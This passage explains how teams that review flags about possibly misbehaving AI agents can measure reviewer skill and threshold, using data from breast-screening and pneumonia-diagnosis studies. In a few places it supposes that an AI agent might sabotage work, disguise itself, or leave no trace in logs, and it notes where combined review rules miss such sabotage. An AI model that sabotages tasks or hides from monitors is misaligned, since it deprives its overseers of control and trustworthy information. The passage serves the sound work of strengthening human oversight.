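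### When investigators can take only 100 cases

So far the example has assumed that somebody investigates every escalated flag. Suppose instead that investigators have time for only 100 flags and take them in no particular order. The mixed team sends them 285, of which 262 come from A. About 13 percent of the 285 are real, so the investigators reach about 13 real cases.

B alone would have sent 47 flags, 25 of them real, and the investigators would have had time to investigate them all. Adding a colleague who escalates 98 percent of real misbehavior therefore roughly halves the number of real cases they investigate. B's escalations are as accurate as before, but the investigators now get to only about a third of them. The team's hit rate rises from 50 to 74 percent, so a safety estimate based on escalations alone would show an improvement.

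If A and B both moved to a c of about 0.49, they would escalate almost exactly 100 flags, and 35 of those would be real. An easier remedy is for each reviewer to attach a suspicion rating to every escalation, so that investigators can start with the highest. The investigators would then reach about 32 real cases without either reviewer changing threshold. This depends on A and B using the rating scale in the same way. If A rates everything two points higher than B does, A's weak cases will go ahead of B's strong ones.

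### Two reviewers for each flag

A company could also have two people read every flag and combine their opinions. For each rule, the table gives the number of real cases escalated, then the number of harmless ones. The first two columns of results assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, meaning that among real cases, or among harmless ones, one reviewer's impression gives no information about another's. The last column assumes that half of the variation in impressions is common to all reviewers. The third reviewer reads only the flags on which the other two disagree, and has a d' of 2 and a c of 0.

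| Rule | A and B, independent errors | Both at c = 0, independent errors | Both at c = 0, half the variation shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per flag | 37 and 248 | 42 and 151 | 42 and 151 |
| Escalate if either does | 49 and 486 | 49 and 278 | 47 and 242 |
| Escalate only if both do | 24 and 11 | 35 and 24 | 37 and 59 |
| Send disagreements to a third | 45 and 86 | 47 and 64 | 44 and 114 |
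| Average the ratings, cut-off at the midpoint | 46 and 75 | 46 and 75 | 44 and 118 |

Under either rule, one reviewer determines most of the outcomes. If either reviewer can escalate alone, the combined results are almost the same as A's, with B adding about half a real case and 11 false alarms. If both have to agree, the results are like B's with half the false alarms.

Adding a third reviewer to settle disagreements between A and B works much better. The result is equivalent to one reviewer with a d' of 2.67, because A's and B's opposite biases roughly cancel and an independent person decides the flags they disagree on. But they disagree on 500 of the 1,000 flags, so the third reviewer has to read half the queue. Two reviewers who both set c at 0 disagree on 267. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) measured this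 extra reading in Scottish breast screening using kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A pair with a kappa of 0.4 sent 36 more cases per 1,000 to a third reader than a pair with a kappa of 0.8.

Averaging combines the ratings before anyone applies a threshold. The average of two independent ratings has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √2, so d' rises from 2 to 2.83. The team applies one cut-off to the average, so it no longer matters that A and B would have set different thresholds. A constant difference in how two people use the scale only shifts the average for that pair. But if the company keeps changing the pairs, part of the old spread in thresholds returns.

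Double reading requires 1,000 extra readings. For two reviewers who already share a threshold, averaging prevents 76 false escalations, so double reading breaks even on time if investigating a false escalation takes as long as about 13 readings, even before counting the four extra real cases it catches. For A and B, averaging prevents 174 false escalations, and the break-even point is about six readings. A company could prevent 98 of those 174 without a second reading by moving both reviewers' thresholds to the midpoint.

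Larger groups of reviewers can decide by vote. *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule* reports an experiment in which group members each voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. Groups of five or seven performed best under a simple majority and worse under stricter rules. The same calculation for five independent reviewers at c = 0 shows why. A simple majority catches 48 real cases with about 30 false alarms. Requiring all five to agree eliminates almost all the false alarms but catches only 21 real cases.

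A simple majority isn't always the best rule, though. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, a study of groups of radiologists, gives the condition under which voting can reduce both kinds of error: the required share of votes must be below the members' average hit rate and above their average false-alarm rate. Three reviewers like B don't meet this condition under a simple majority, since each has a hit rate of exactly one half. Their majority catches 25 real cases, the same as one of them alone. If one vote out of three is enough, they catch 44, with 63 false alarms. The voting rule is also a threshold, and a company can use it to offset its reviewers' thresholds.

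The makeup of the group also matters, because large differences in threshold do less harm when the thresholds lie on both sides of the best value. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy*, which studied spinal images, a majority of three beat the best of the three only when their scores (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) were within about 0.17 of each other. Differences in threshold alone can exceed that limit. A colleague at the midpoint scores 0.68, which is 0.21 more than the equally skilled A and B. If their errors are independent, a majority of those three still beats the colleague, scoring 0.82. If a second person like A replaces B, the majority scores 0.66, slightly less than the colleague alone.

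### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The assumption that reviewers' errors are independent is optimistic. An odd command that somebody had authorized will look suspicious to every reviewer who doesn't know about the authorization, so a second opinion won't help.

Metz and Shen (1992), in *Gains in Accuracy from Replicated Readings of Diagnostic Images*, attribute variation in readers' impressions to differences among cases, differences among readers, and differences between one reader's repeated readings of the same case. Averaging across readers reduces the last two but not the first. Metz and Shen predicted the gains in accuracy for normally distributed impressions from equivalent readers, and found similar gains when they averaged five radiologists' coarser confidence ratings of mammograms.

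Let r be the share of the variation that all reviewers have in common. Averaging n of them gives

d' of the average = d' / √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r at 0.5, two reviewers have a combined d' of 2.31 instead of 2.83. Adding more reviewers can't raise it above 2.83, the level two independent reviewers reach. Averaging two reviewers at c = 0 prevents 33 false escalations instead of 76, so it breaks even when an investigation takes as much work as about 30 readings, up from 13.

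If r is 1, the reviewers have identical impressions and a second reading adds no information. Letting either reviewer escalate then gives exactly A's results, requiring both to agree gives exactly B's, and sending disagreements to a third reviewer gives the third reviewer's. The company would be paying for two or three readings when one person using the right threshold could produce the same results.

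Sharing affects each rule differently. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a radiologist and an AI device reading the same images. When both have to be positive, correlation on diseased cases helps, because the two are more likely to recognize the same disease. Correlation on healthy cases hurts, because they raise the same false alarms. When either positive is enough, both effects reverse. The last column of the table follows this pattern. Sharing raises the number of real cases that both reviewers escalate from 35 to 37, but also the number of harmless ones from 24 to 59. A company that requires two reviewers to agree should therefore worry most about harmless activity that looks bad to everyone. If either reviewer can escalate alone, the main worry should be sabotage that looks innocent to everyone.

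Some of the variation arises because the same reader can rate the same case differently on different readings. In *Gains in accuracy from averaging ratings of abnormality* (Swensson, Gur and colleagues, 1999), six radiologists rated 529 chest films six times each. Averaging each radiologist's own six ratings produced a 30 percent relative gain in accuracy. A company with only one qualified reviewer could therefore benefit somewhat from having that person reread difficult flags later without seeing the earlier rating.

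Breast screening suggests that two reviewers can miss largely the same cases. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) followed up 106,093 Dutch mammograms for two years. A single radiologist caught 63.9 percent of the cancers on average, and referring every woman whom either of two radiologists considered positive would have caught 68.8 percent. If the radiologists' errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 87 percent. The study exaggerates the overlap, partly because the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, though the readers tried not to look before deciding. Some of the cancers also appeared only after the screening, so no reader could have found them. Likewise, a second reviewer could not find sabotage that leaves no trace in the log.

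*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* reports similar evidence of overlapping errors in Danish screening. First readers wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of women without cancer, but arbitrators, who saw only examinations that a reader had already flagged, wrongly flagged 47.5 percent. If errors were independent, healthy women who reached an arbitrator would look no more suspicious than any others. The arbitrators may also have lowered their thresholds because they knew a colleague was worried. Strong overlap reduces the benefit of a second opinion but doesn't remove it. The combined reading caught 74.0 percent of cancers, against 63.5 and 67.8 percent for the first and second readers, with about the same false-alarm rate. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women, a consensus of two readers also found more cancers than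 either reader alone, without more false positives.

Reviewers can also create overlap by deferring to each other. In the Scottish service, de Vries and colleagues found that second readers, who could look at the first reader's opinion, agreed with it more often when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. They found no link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection rate, but they had no data on cancers that surfaced between screenings, where the harm would appear. A company can prevent this by hiding the first opinion until the second reviewer has recorded a decision.

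Choosing reviewers with different training might reduce the rest. In the study by Duijm and colleagues, pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the images, also read each mammogram. Adding such a pair to one radiologist, and referring every woman whose mammogram any of them considered positive, would have raised sensitivity from 63.9 to 75.2 percent, more than adding a second radiologist did. But only about 11 percent of the extra women referred had cancer, compared with 24 percent of those added by a second radiologist. The radiographers may have noticed different things, but they probably also had a lower threshold, and the totals don't show how much each difference contributed.

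## Breast screening in England: measuring disagreement when real cases are rare

No company has published flag-review records comparable to those from breast screening, which cover a very large number of cases, each judged separately by two people, with years of follow-up that reveal most of the right answers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers mammograms from 401,682 women at 22 centres between 2012 and 2014. Two of 192 trained readers examined each mammogram without seeing each other's opinion, and each decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, which corresponds to escalating a flag. Arbitration settled their disagreements. Nearly all the cases were harmless, as with flags. But cancers don't deliberately disguise themselves, as an AI system might, so any conclusion about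 AI oversight drawn from these data is an inference.

The readers made these decisions about the 86,287 women who came for their first screen:

| | Second reader recalled | Second reader did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled | 5,179 | 3,076 | 8,255 |
| First reader did not | 2,466 | 75,566 | 78,032 |
| Total | 7,645 | 78,642 | 86,287 |

### Four scores for one table

The simplest score is percentage agreement. The readers made the same decision about 80,745 women, or 93.6 percent. Most of that comes from women whom hardly any reader would have recalled, so statisticians usually correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Three common corrections have the same form:

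score = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement here is 6.4 percent. The scores differ only in what they count as chance.

Cohen's kappa is calculated against two hypothetical readers who keep the actual recall rates (9.6 percent for the first and 8.9 percent for the second) but pick women at random. They would disagree about 16.7 percent of women, which gives a kappa of 0.62. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is calculated against readers who toss coins and so disagree half the time, which gives 0.87. Gwet's agreement coefficient (AC) sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average recall rate. With π at 9.2 percent, chance agreement is 16.7 percent and chance disagreement is 83.3 percent, which gives 0.92. Quinn and colleagues report these scores out of 100, as 61.6, 87.2 and 92.3.

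Follow-up makes it possible to repeat the calculation separately for women with and without cancer.

| Women at first screens | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Gwet's AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,279 with cancer | 89.8% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85,008 without cancer | 93.6% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The readers disagreed more often about women with cancer, yet kappa is higher for those women because it compares observed disagreement with the disagreement that random picking would produce. Readers recalled nearly 60 percent of the women with cancer, and random picking at that rate would produce 48 percent disagreement. They recalled fewer than 9 percent of the women without cancer, for whom random picking would produce only 16 percent. The observed disagreement was 10 percent for women with cancer, about a fifth of what random picking would produce, and 6 percent for women without cancer,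 more than a third of what it would produce.

Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable when the outcome is rare or when its frequency differs between the groups being compared, and that the other three measures should replace it. They are right about comparing groups. If a company used kappa to compare reviewers of two kinds of flag, and one kind were escalated more often, it could easily rank the two groups in the wrong order.

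The replacements also have a serious weakness. Two readers who recalled women at random, at the rates in the first table, would agree on 83 percent of them and have a Gwet's AC of 0.80. Their kappa would be zero, which fairly reflects that their decisions are unrelated.

A recent study of scientific reviewing, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), shows why this matters. Pairs of scientists judged whether individual criticisms in peer reviews were correct. On 568 criticisms written by people, they agreed 84.7 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.12 and a Gwet's AC of 0.81. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the two statistics to the scientists judging most criticisms correct, and they prefer the AC. But if both members of a pair called criticisms incorrect about equally often, these figures imply that they agreed a criticism was incorrect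 only about 11 times and disagreed about 87 times. So when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other usually didn't. On 340 criticisms written by AI, agreement was 87.6 percent, and the same assumption gives counts of about 25 and 42. Kappa was much higher for these criticisms, at 0.47, while the AC was only slightly higher, at 0.84, and so almost entirely hid the difference.

In flag review, "escalate" is the rare answer and the one a company most needs its reviewers to agree on. A high AC could just reflect a shared habit of dismissing flags. Kappa can also be uninformative. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, it fell to exactly zero on some sets of items because one annotator had given the same answer every time. The same would happen if one reviewer dismissed every flag, however good the other reviewer was.

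Measuring how often the second reader also recalled women whom the first reader had recalled avoids most of these difficulties. At women's first screens, this happened 63 percent of the time overall, 93 percent of the time for women with cancer and 60 percent of the time for women without it.

Even this figure depends on the readers working separately. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed data on 1.1 million women from the trial that also supplied Quinn and colleagues' data, and included centers where the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6 percent of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0 percent if they could. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made practically no difference. Readers thus seem to lower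 their threshold when they know a colleague was suspicious, without raising it when they know the colleague wasn't. The centers chose their own practice, so other differences between them may have contributed.

### The first reader's skill and threshold

None of the agreement scores gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, but the follow-up data do. At first screens the first reader recalled 738 of the 1,279 women with cancer and 7,517 of the 85,008 without, so H is 0.577 and F is 0.088. Then

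d' = z(0.577) − z(0.088) = 0.19 + 1.35 = 1.54

c = −(0.19 − 1.35) / 2 = 0.58

The second reader has a d' of 1.65 and a c of 0.57, which suggests slightly more skill and the same threshold. Cooper and colleagues also found that second readers did better, and suspect that senior staff more often read second.

At later screens, where readers can compare the new mammogram with earlier ones, the first reader's d' is 1.86 and c is 0.94. Both skill and threshold are clearly higher than at first screens, yet kappa is 0.62 in both groups. Percentage agreement rises from 93.6 to 97.2 percent, but such a rise could come from greater skill or merely from a stricter threshold. Greater skill can't explain the stricter threshold, since a more skilled reader should use a lower c for a given β above 1. Rarer disease can't explain it either, because cancer was slightly more common among the women at later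 screens. Readers may be following the NHS's separate recall standards for first and later screens.

These values of d' and c come from the pooled decisions of 186 readers. If the readers' thresholds differ, pooling makes the typical reader look less skilled. For instance, if individual thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.5, a pooled d' of 1.54 would correspond to about 1.73 for each reader.

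The other warning is that d' and c can depend heavily on which cancers are counted. Of the 1,279 cancers, 720 were found by the screening, 172 appeared before the next appointment, and 387 were found by the next screen, about three years later. Many of the later ones were probably too small to see, or did not exist, when the readers looked. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 115,973 British women. It detected 54.1 percent of all cancers up to and including the next round, but 91.3 percent of those that the original screening had found, with a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent either way. The first definition gives a d' of 1.7 and a c of 0.74, and the second gives a d' of 2.9 and a c of 0.10, although the system, the mammograms and the cut-off were the same.

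Counting only the cancers that screening found overstates readers' accuracy, because it leaves out those that every reader missed. Counting every later cancer as a miss includes some that readers had no chance of finding. A company would face the same choice of definition if it discovered months later that an agent had been sabotaging its work, because only some of the logs that reviewers dismissed would have contained evidence.

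### Cancers that both readers passed

The first reader passed 541 of the 1,279 cancers at first screens and the second passed 512. If their errors had been independent, both would have passed about 217 of the same cancers (541 × 512 / 1,279). In fact, both passed 461. Recalling every woman whom either reader suspected would therefore have caught 64 percent of the cancers, compared with 83 percent if the errors had been independent. The Dutch screening study by Duijm and colleagues had already suggested such an overlap, but its second readers could see the first opinion. The English readers reported working blind, so deference is unlikely to explain much of the overlap in their errors.

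False alarms overlap even more. Both readers recalled 4,492 of the same healthy women, compared with about 608 if their errors had been independent.

Percentage agreement counts every agreement as a success, even when both readers are wrong. The readers agreed about 1,148 women with cancer, but both had wrongly passed 461 (40 percent) of them.

An obvious explanation for the 461 shared misses is that some of the cancers were not yet visible to anyone. This could be the whole explanation only if about 455 of them were invisible. That would leave six visible cancers that both readers passed, which is about as many as we would expect if their errors on visible cancers were independent.

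Radiologists have re-examined earlier images to try to find out how many later cancers were already visible. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* (Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues, 2025) reports such a review for 20 years of Dutch screening. Two radiologists first judged the earlier mammogram without seeing the later one. They concluded that readers had missed 21.1 percent of the cancers found at the next round, and 25.7 percent of those that appeared between a woman's first screen and her next. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* summarizes similar work in Wales, which classed 17.7 percent of 692 cancers that appeared between screens as missed. All the women in the Dutch review had developed cancer, so the radiologists had reason to look harder than in ordinary screening, and the true shares may be somewhat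 lower.

The AI system that Kelly and colleagues tested flagged about a quarter of the later cancers on the earlier mammogram. In just over half of those cases, it marked the exact spot where the cancer later appeared, so about one in seven of the later cancers had already left a trace that the system could detect.

If a fifth of the 461 cancers were visible, both readers missed the same 92 or so visible cancers, compared with about 27 if their errors had been independent. If one in seven was visible, they both missed about 66, compared with about 19. On this evidence, most of the cancers that both readers missed were probably invisible, but the readers also overlooked many of the same visible ones.

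Readers may have seen faint signs of some of these cancers and decided against a recall, rather than overlooking them. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* reviewed 91 cancers found at the next round of a screening trial. It classed 19 percent as missed and 51 percent as not visible earlier, while another 31 percent had shown "minimal signs". The Dutch review did not count these as missed, since a minimal sign has only about a 0.5 percent chance of being malignant and Dutch readers are not supposed to recall women for one. Two readers who both pass a minimal sign may be equally observant and share a threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of these cancers but would mean recalling many more women. According to AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate*, British screening would need 176 to 186 recalls at first screens to find one cancer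 that would otherwise appear before the next appointment.

A company could make the same distinction when two reviewers dismiss a flag that turns out to be real. Someone who knows the flag was real could reread the log and record whether the evidence was absent, faint or plain. If it was absent, the company needs better logging, and if it was faint, the company may need to reconsider the escalation threshold. Training the reviewers is the natural remedy only if the evidence was plain.

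### Pairs of lenient readers

Quinn and colleagues also asked whether readers who recall many women agree less. They classified 144 readers by recall rate using the first six months of each center's data, then examined those readers' decisions in the remaining months. For first screens, a low rate was 6 percent or less and a high rate was 10 percent or more. Percentage agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC were all highest when both readers had low rates and lowest when both had high rates. Kappa showed no clear pattern. Quinn and colleagues infer that high-recall readers differ in which additional women they recall.

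Signal detection theory predicts the same pattern for readers of equal skill, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that high-recall readers are less skilled or less consistent. Suppose the hypothetical reviewers A and B, who both have a d' of 2, each get a partner with exactly the same skill and threshold. The pairs review 1,000 flags, of which 50 are real, and their errors are independent.

| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC | Flags that only one of the two escalates |
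|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and a reviewer like A | 52% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 239 and 239 |
| B and a reviewer like B | 93% | 0.24 | 0.93 | 34 and 34 |
| A and B | 50% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 489 by A, 11 by B |

The two lenient reviewers share a threshold but still disagree about almost half of the flags, because their threshold runs through the middle of the harmless cases, where a slight difference in impression is enough to change the decision. The two strict reviewers agree about nearly everything because few cases are near their threshold. By percentage agreement or kappa, A and A's double agree barely more than A and B do, and by Gwet's AC they agree less.

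The last column does separate the pairs, because it shows which way the disagreements go. The English totals of 3,076 and 2,466 are fairly even, but they don't show whether individual readers shared a threshold, because the same person could be the first reader for one woman and the second for another. Checking this would require a separate table for each pair of readers.

### Eight Dutch radiologists

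The Dutch study of 106,093 double-read mammograms is much smaller, but Duijm and colleagues published results for each of their eight radiologists. When they read a mammogram first, without another radiologist's opinion, the radiologists referred between 0.9 and 1.5 percent of women. Sensitivity ranged from 51.5 to 75.0 percent and tended to be higher among those who referred more women (a correlation of 0.75), as it would if they were at different points on similar ROC curves. Months of experience had almost no relation to how many women a radiologist referred.

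Calculated from the published counts, the eight radiologists' d' values range from 2.5 to 3.0 and their c values from 0.85 to 1.24. Each radiologist's first readings included only 68 to 121 cancers, so the standard error is about 0.14 for d' and 0.07 for c. Chance alone could fairly easily produce the spread in d', but it would rarely produce such a large spread in c. The radiologists therefore appear to have differed in threshold, and the evidence that they differed in skill is weak.

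One result doesn't fit this picture well. Two of the eight were specialist breast radiologists who supervised the others' quality reviews. They did 22 percent of the second readings but found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. As first readers they had d' values of 2.8 and 2.9, close to the average. Duijm and colleagues had no explanation. The specialists may have been better at defending a suspicion when the two readers met to discuss a disagreement, a skill that d' for a lone reader doesn't measure.

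The Dutch d' values aren't comparable with the English 1.54, because the Dutch count includes 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the English one 14.8. The English count is higher largely because that study followed women for longer and included cancers found at the next round. Recall rates are easier to compare. About nine in ten of the Dutch mammograms came from later screens, where a recall rate of 4 percent marked a low-recall reader in England. The Dutch radiologist who referred the most women referred only 1.5 percent. Recall rates differ more between the two countries' programs than among the eight Dutch radiologists. Likewise, reviewers at each of two AI companies could agree closely with their own colleagues, while the two groups respond very differently to the same flag.

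Dutch second readers later worked blind, without knowing the first reader's decision. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 digital mammograms read this way. A single reader recalled 3.0 percent of women and found 616 cancers. The second reader found another 82, an increase of 13 percent, compared with 7 percent in the earlier study. Blinding may have made the second opinion more useful, but the program had also moved from film to digital images and was recalling more women, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of blinding.

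### Figures for a team that reviews AI flags

When the correct decisions aren't known, agreement between reviewers is weak evidence of accuracy. Two reviewers who make opposite decisions about a flag can't both be right, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error rates, because both reviewers can make the same mistake.

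A team should publish all four cells of the table for each pair of reviewers, because the direction of their disagreements can indicate a difference in threshold. Readers can also use the cells to calculate percentage agreement, kappa, PABAK or Gwet's AC. The team should also state whether either reviewer could see the other's decision. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), which reports on three people labeling newspaper articles, shows why it is useful to treat pairs separately. Overall agreement was 87.5 percent, but the three pairs agreed on 75.0, 92.5 and 95.0 percent of their articles. Each pair shared only 40 articles, so the reported margins of error are wide, and the 95 percent interval for the weakest pair's kappa runs from 0.16 to 0.73.

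For seeded cases, the team should make separate tables for real and harmless cases so it can calculate each reviewer's d' and c. The table for real cases also shows how many of them both reviewers dismissed. Going by the Dutch radiologists, about 100 real cases per reviewer would let the team estimate d' to within roughly 0.3. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who is much weaker than the rest, but not to rank reviewers of similar skill.

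## Pneumonia diagnosis by US veterans' radiologists: separating skill from threshold in routine decisions

In most review work, one person decides each case, and the correct answer is later known for only some cases. The English mammogram study had two readers for every mammogram and years of follow-up that revealed most of the correct answers. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from threshold without either advantage, using emergency-department records from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Their main sample covers 3,199 radiologists, who read 4,663,840 chest X-rays at 104 VHA sites between 1999 and 2015.

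The decision was whether a patient had pneumonia and needed antibiotics. If a patient takes antibiotics and recovers, researchers usually can't tell whether the patient had the disease. Without treatment, pneumonia gets worse and the patient tends to come back. Chan and colleagues therefore counted a miss whenever a patient had no pneumonia diagnosis at first but received one at a VHA facility within 10 days. They had no direct way to count false alarms.

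Diagnosis and miss rates varied a good deal among the radiologists. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates raises the chance of a miss from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. Miss rates are shares of all patients, not just those with pneumonia. The figures exclude X-rays unrelated to pneumonia, such as those for a broken rib, and adjust for disease that began after the visit.

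### Why random assignment matters

A radiologist whose patients are sicker than a colleague's will diagnose more pneumonia and, with the same skill and threshold, will also miss more of it. Anyone comparing their records could mistake a hard caseload for poor judgment. Random assignment removes this problem by giving each radiologist the same mix of patients over many cases, so any difference in results must come from the radiologist or from chance.

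An X-ray at the VHA normally goes to whoever is on call, not to a randomly chosen radiologist, so Chan and colleagues compared radiologists at the same site and adjusted for the hour, day of the week and month. They then tested 77 characteristics of the patients and X-ray orders, including age, earlier illnesses and vital signs. Together, these strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia, with an F-statistic (a measure of joint predictive power) of 608, but barely predicted whether the patient would get a radiologist with a high diagnosis rate, with an F-statistic of 2.3. At the 44 sites where patients' ages showed no detectable imbalance between radiologists, the F-statistic for radiologist assignment was 1.4.

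### A test for equal skill

Let S be the share of patients who have pneumonia, which random assignment makes the same for every radiologist. A radiologist with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F then has

miss rate M = S(1 − H)

diagnosis rate P = SH + (1 − S)F

Two equally skilled radiologists share an ROC curve. The one who diagnoses more is further along it, where H and F are both at least as high. If ΔH and ΔF are the differences between the two, then

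ΔM / ΔP = −SΔH / [SΔH + (1 − S)ΔF]

Neither term in the denominator can be negative, so the ratio must lie between −1 and 0. It is −1 if every extra diagnosis is a pneumonia that the stricter radiologist would have missed, and 0 if every extra diagnosis is a false alarm.

A positive ratio means that the radiologist who diagnoses more also misses more. Moving along a single curve can't produce that, so this radiologist must be the less skilled of the two. If the ratio is below −1, misses fall by more than diagnoses rise, which requires fewer false alarms as well as more hits, so the radiologist who diagnoses more is the more skilled. The test doesn't require bell curves, assumptions about costs or a value for S. But a ratio between −1 and 0 doesn't prove equal skill, because a large difference in threshold can mask a modest difference in skill.

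Chance can push any one pair of radiologists outside the permitted range, so Chan and colleagues estimated a single slope across all of them. They measured each radiologist's diagnosis rate on other patients, which kept a patient's own result from affecting both sides of the comparison. The slope was +0.29 (standard error 0.03), meaning that patients whose radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often were also more likely to come back with it untreated. The sensible explanation is that the radiologists differed in skill and the less skilled ones tended to diagnose more, not that a diagnosis makes this outcome more likely.

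That tendency isn't universal. Among the eight Dutch breast radiologists, those who referred more women also found a larger share of the cancers, as equally skilled readers would. But *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) reports a similar tendency among six examiners who classified salivary gland growths as benign or malignant. The two with the lowest d', 0.97 and 0.83, were also the only two with a negative c.

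### Estimates of skill and of the cost of a miss

The slope shows that skill differs but not by how much, so Chan and colleagues needed a model with more assumptions to measure the difference. Each patient has an underlying severity, which follows a standard bell curve, and has pneumonia if the severity exceeds a fixed level *v*. The radiologist receives a signal that also follows a standard bell curve. The signal's correlation with severity, *a*, is the radiologist's accuracy, with 1 for perfect information and 0 for none. Each radiologist also has a miss weight *m*, the number of false alarms the radiologist considers as bad as one miss.

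After a signal of strength w, the patient's severity has a mean of aw and a standard deviation of √(1 − a²). The probability that the patient is healthy is therefore the area of a standard bell curve to the left of (v − aw)/√(1 − a²). A diagnosis is worthwhile when m times the probability of pneumonia exceeds the probability of health, or in other words when the probability of health is below m/(1 + m). Setting the two expressions equal gives the best cut-off on the signal:

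t = [v − √(1 − a²) × z(m/(1 + m))] / a

Chan and colleagues estimated v at 1.635, which means 5.1 percent of the patients at risk had pneumonia. Accuracy averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The miss weight averaged 6.71 and ranged from 5.60 to 7.91.

A miss weight of 6.71 means diagnosing pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/7.71, or 13 percent. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, this threshold varies only from about 15 to 11 percent. On these estimates, the radiologists nearly agreed on how probable pneumonia had to be before they diagnosed it, but differed much more in how well they could judge that probability.

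In the model, giving every radiologist the same accuracy reduces the spread of diagnosis rates by 39 percent and the spread of miss rates by 78 percent. Giving them all the same miss weight reduces the spread of diagnosis rates by 29 percent and hardly changes the spread of miss rates. A manager who attributed all the variation in diagnosis rates to caution or leniency would overlook differences in accuracy, which are a large part of the cause.

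### Why less skilled readers diagnose more

Suppose two radiologists both have a miss weight of 6.71. If one has an accuracy of 0.934, the formula gives a cut-off of 1.32, and that radiologist diagnoses 9.4 percent of patients at risk and misses 0.5 percent. If the other has an accuracy of 0.756, the cut-off is 1.19, and that radiologist diagnoses 11.8 percent and misses 1.6 percent. Both diagnose pneumonia when its probability is above 13 percent, but the less accurate radiologist has more patients in whom the X-ray can't bring the probability below that level.

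If the evidence is poor enough, the pattern reverses. The equal-width bell curves used for reviewers A and B show this, with the same prevalence and miss weight as for pneumonia:

| Skill d' | Best threshold c | Share of patients diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 1.02 | 7.6% |

The reader with a d' of 1 diagnoses fewer patients than the reader with a d' of 2 because even a worrying image rarely raises the probability of pneumonia above 13 percent. As skill falls, the best c rises steadily, but the diagnosis rate first rises and then falls. The most and least skilled readers diagnose the same share of patients, so a hospital could not tell them apart by diagnosis rate alone.

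### The harm from equal escalation rates

Reviewers who differ in skill can escalate different shares of flags even when they use the same threshold, so a company that notices one reviewer escalating three times as many flags as another might be wrong to tell both to escalate the same share. Suppose that each reviewer receives 1,000 flags, of which 50 are real, and that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Both should then set their threshold, c, at 0. At that threshold, a reviewer with a skill level, d', of 3 escalates 110 flags, 47 of them real, and a reviewer with a d' of 1 escalates 328, 35 of them real.

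Now the company tells each of them to escalate 219 flags. The total number of escalations stays the same, but the team catches 77 real cases instead of 81. To meet the target, the more skilled reviewer has to escalate flags with less than a 1 percent chance of being real, while the other dismisses flags with almost a 7 percent chance. An equal escalation rate is therefore a poor definition of a shared threshold when reviewers differ in skill.

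For pneumonia, the estimated harm is close to zero. Chan and colleagues simulated several policies and scored them on a scale where current practice is 0 and making no errors is 1. They treated one missed case as equally bad as 6.71 false alarms.

| Policy | Change in score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The same diagnosis rate for every radiologist | −0.002 | 0.015 |
| The best threshold for each radiologist's skill | +0.004 | 0.020 |
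| Raise the least skilled quarter to the 25th percentile of skill | +0.059 | 0.016 |
| Combine the signals of two radiologists | +0.348 | 0.024 |

The simulation suggests that equal rates would bring little benefit, but it doesn't establish that they would do harm, because the standard error in the first row is more than seven times the estimate. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a plain-language summary by the same three economists, overstates the result in saying that a fixed threshold would lead to worse outcomes. The case for improving skill is much stronger, but the last row assumes that two radiologists make independent errors. Chan and colleagues treat that assumption as an upper bound, and the breast-screening results suggest it is far too optimistic.

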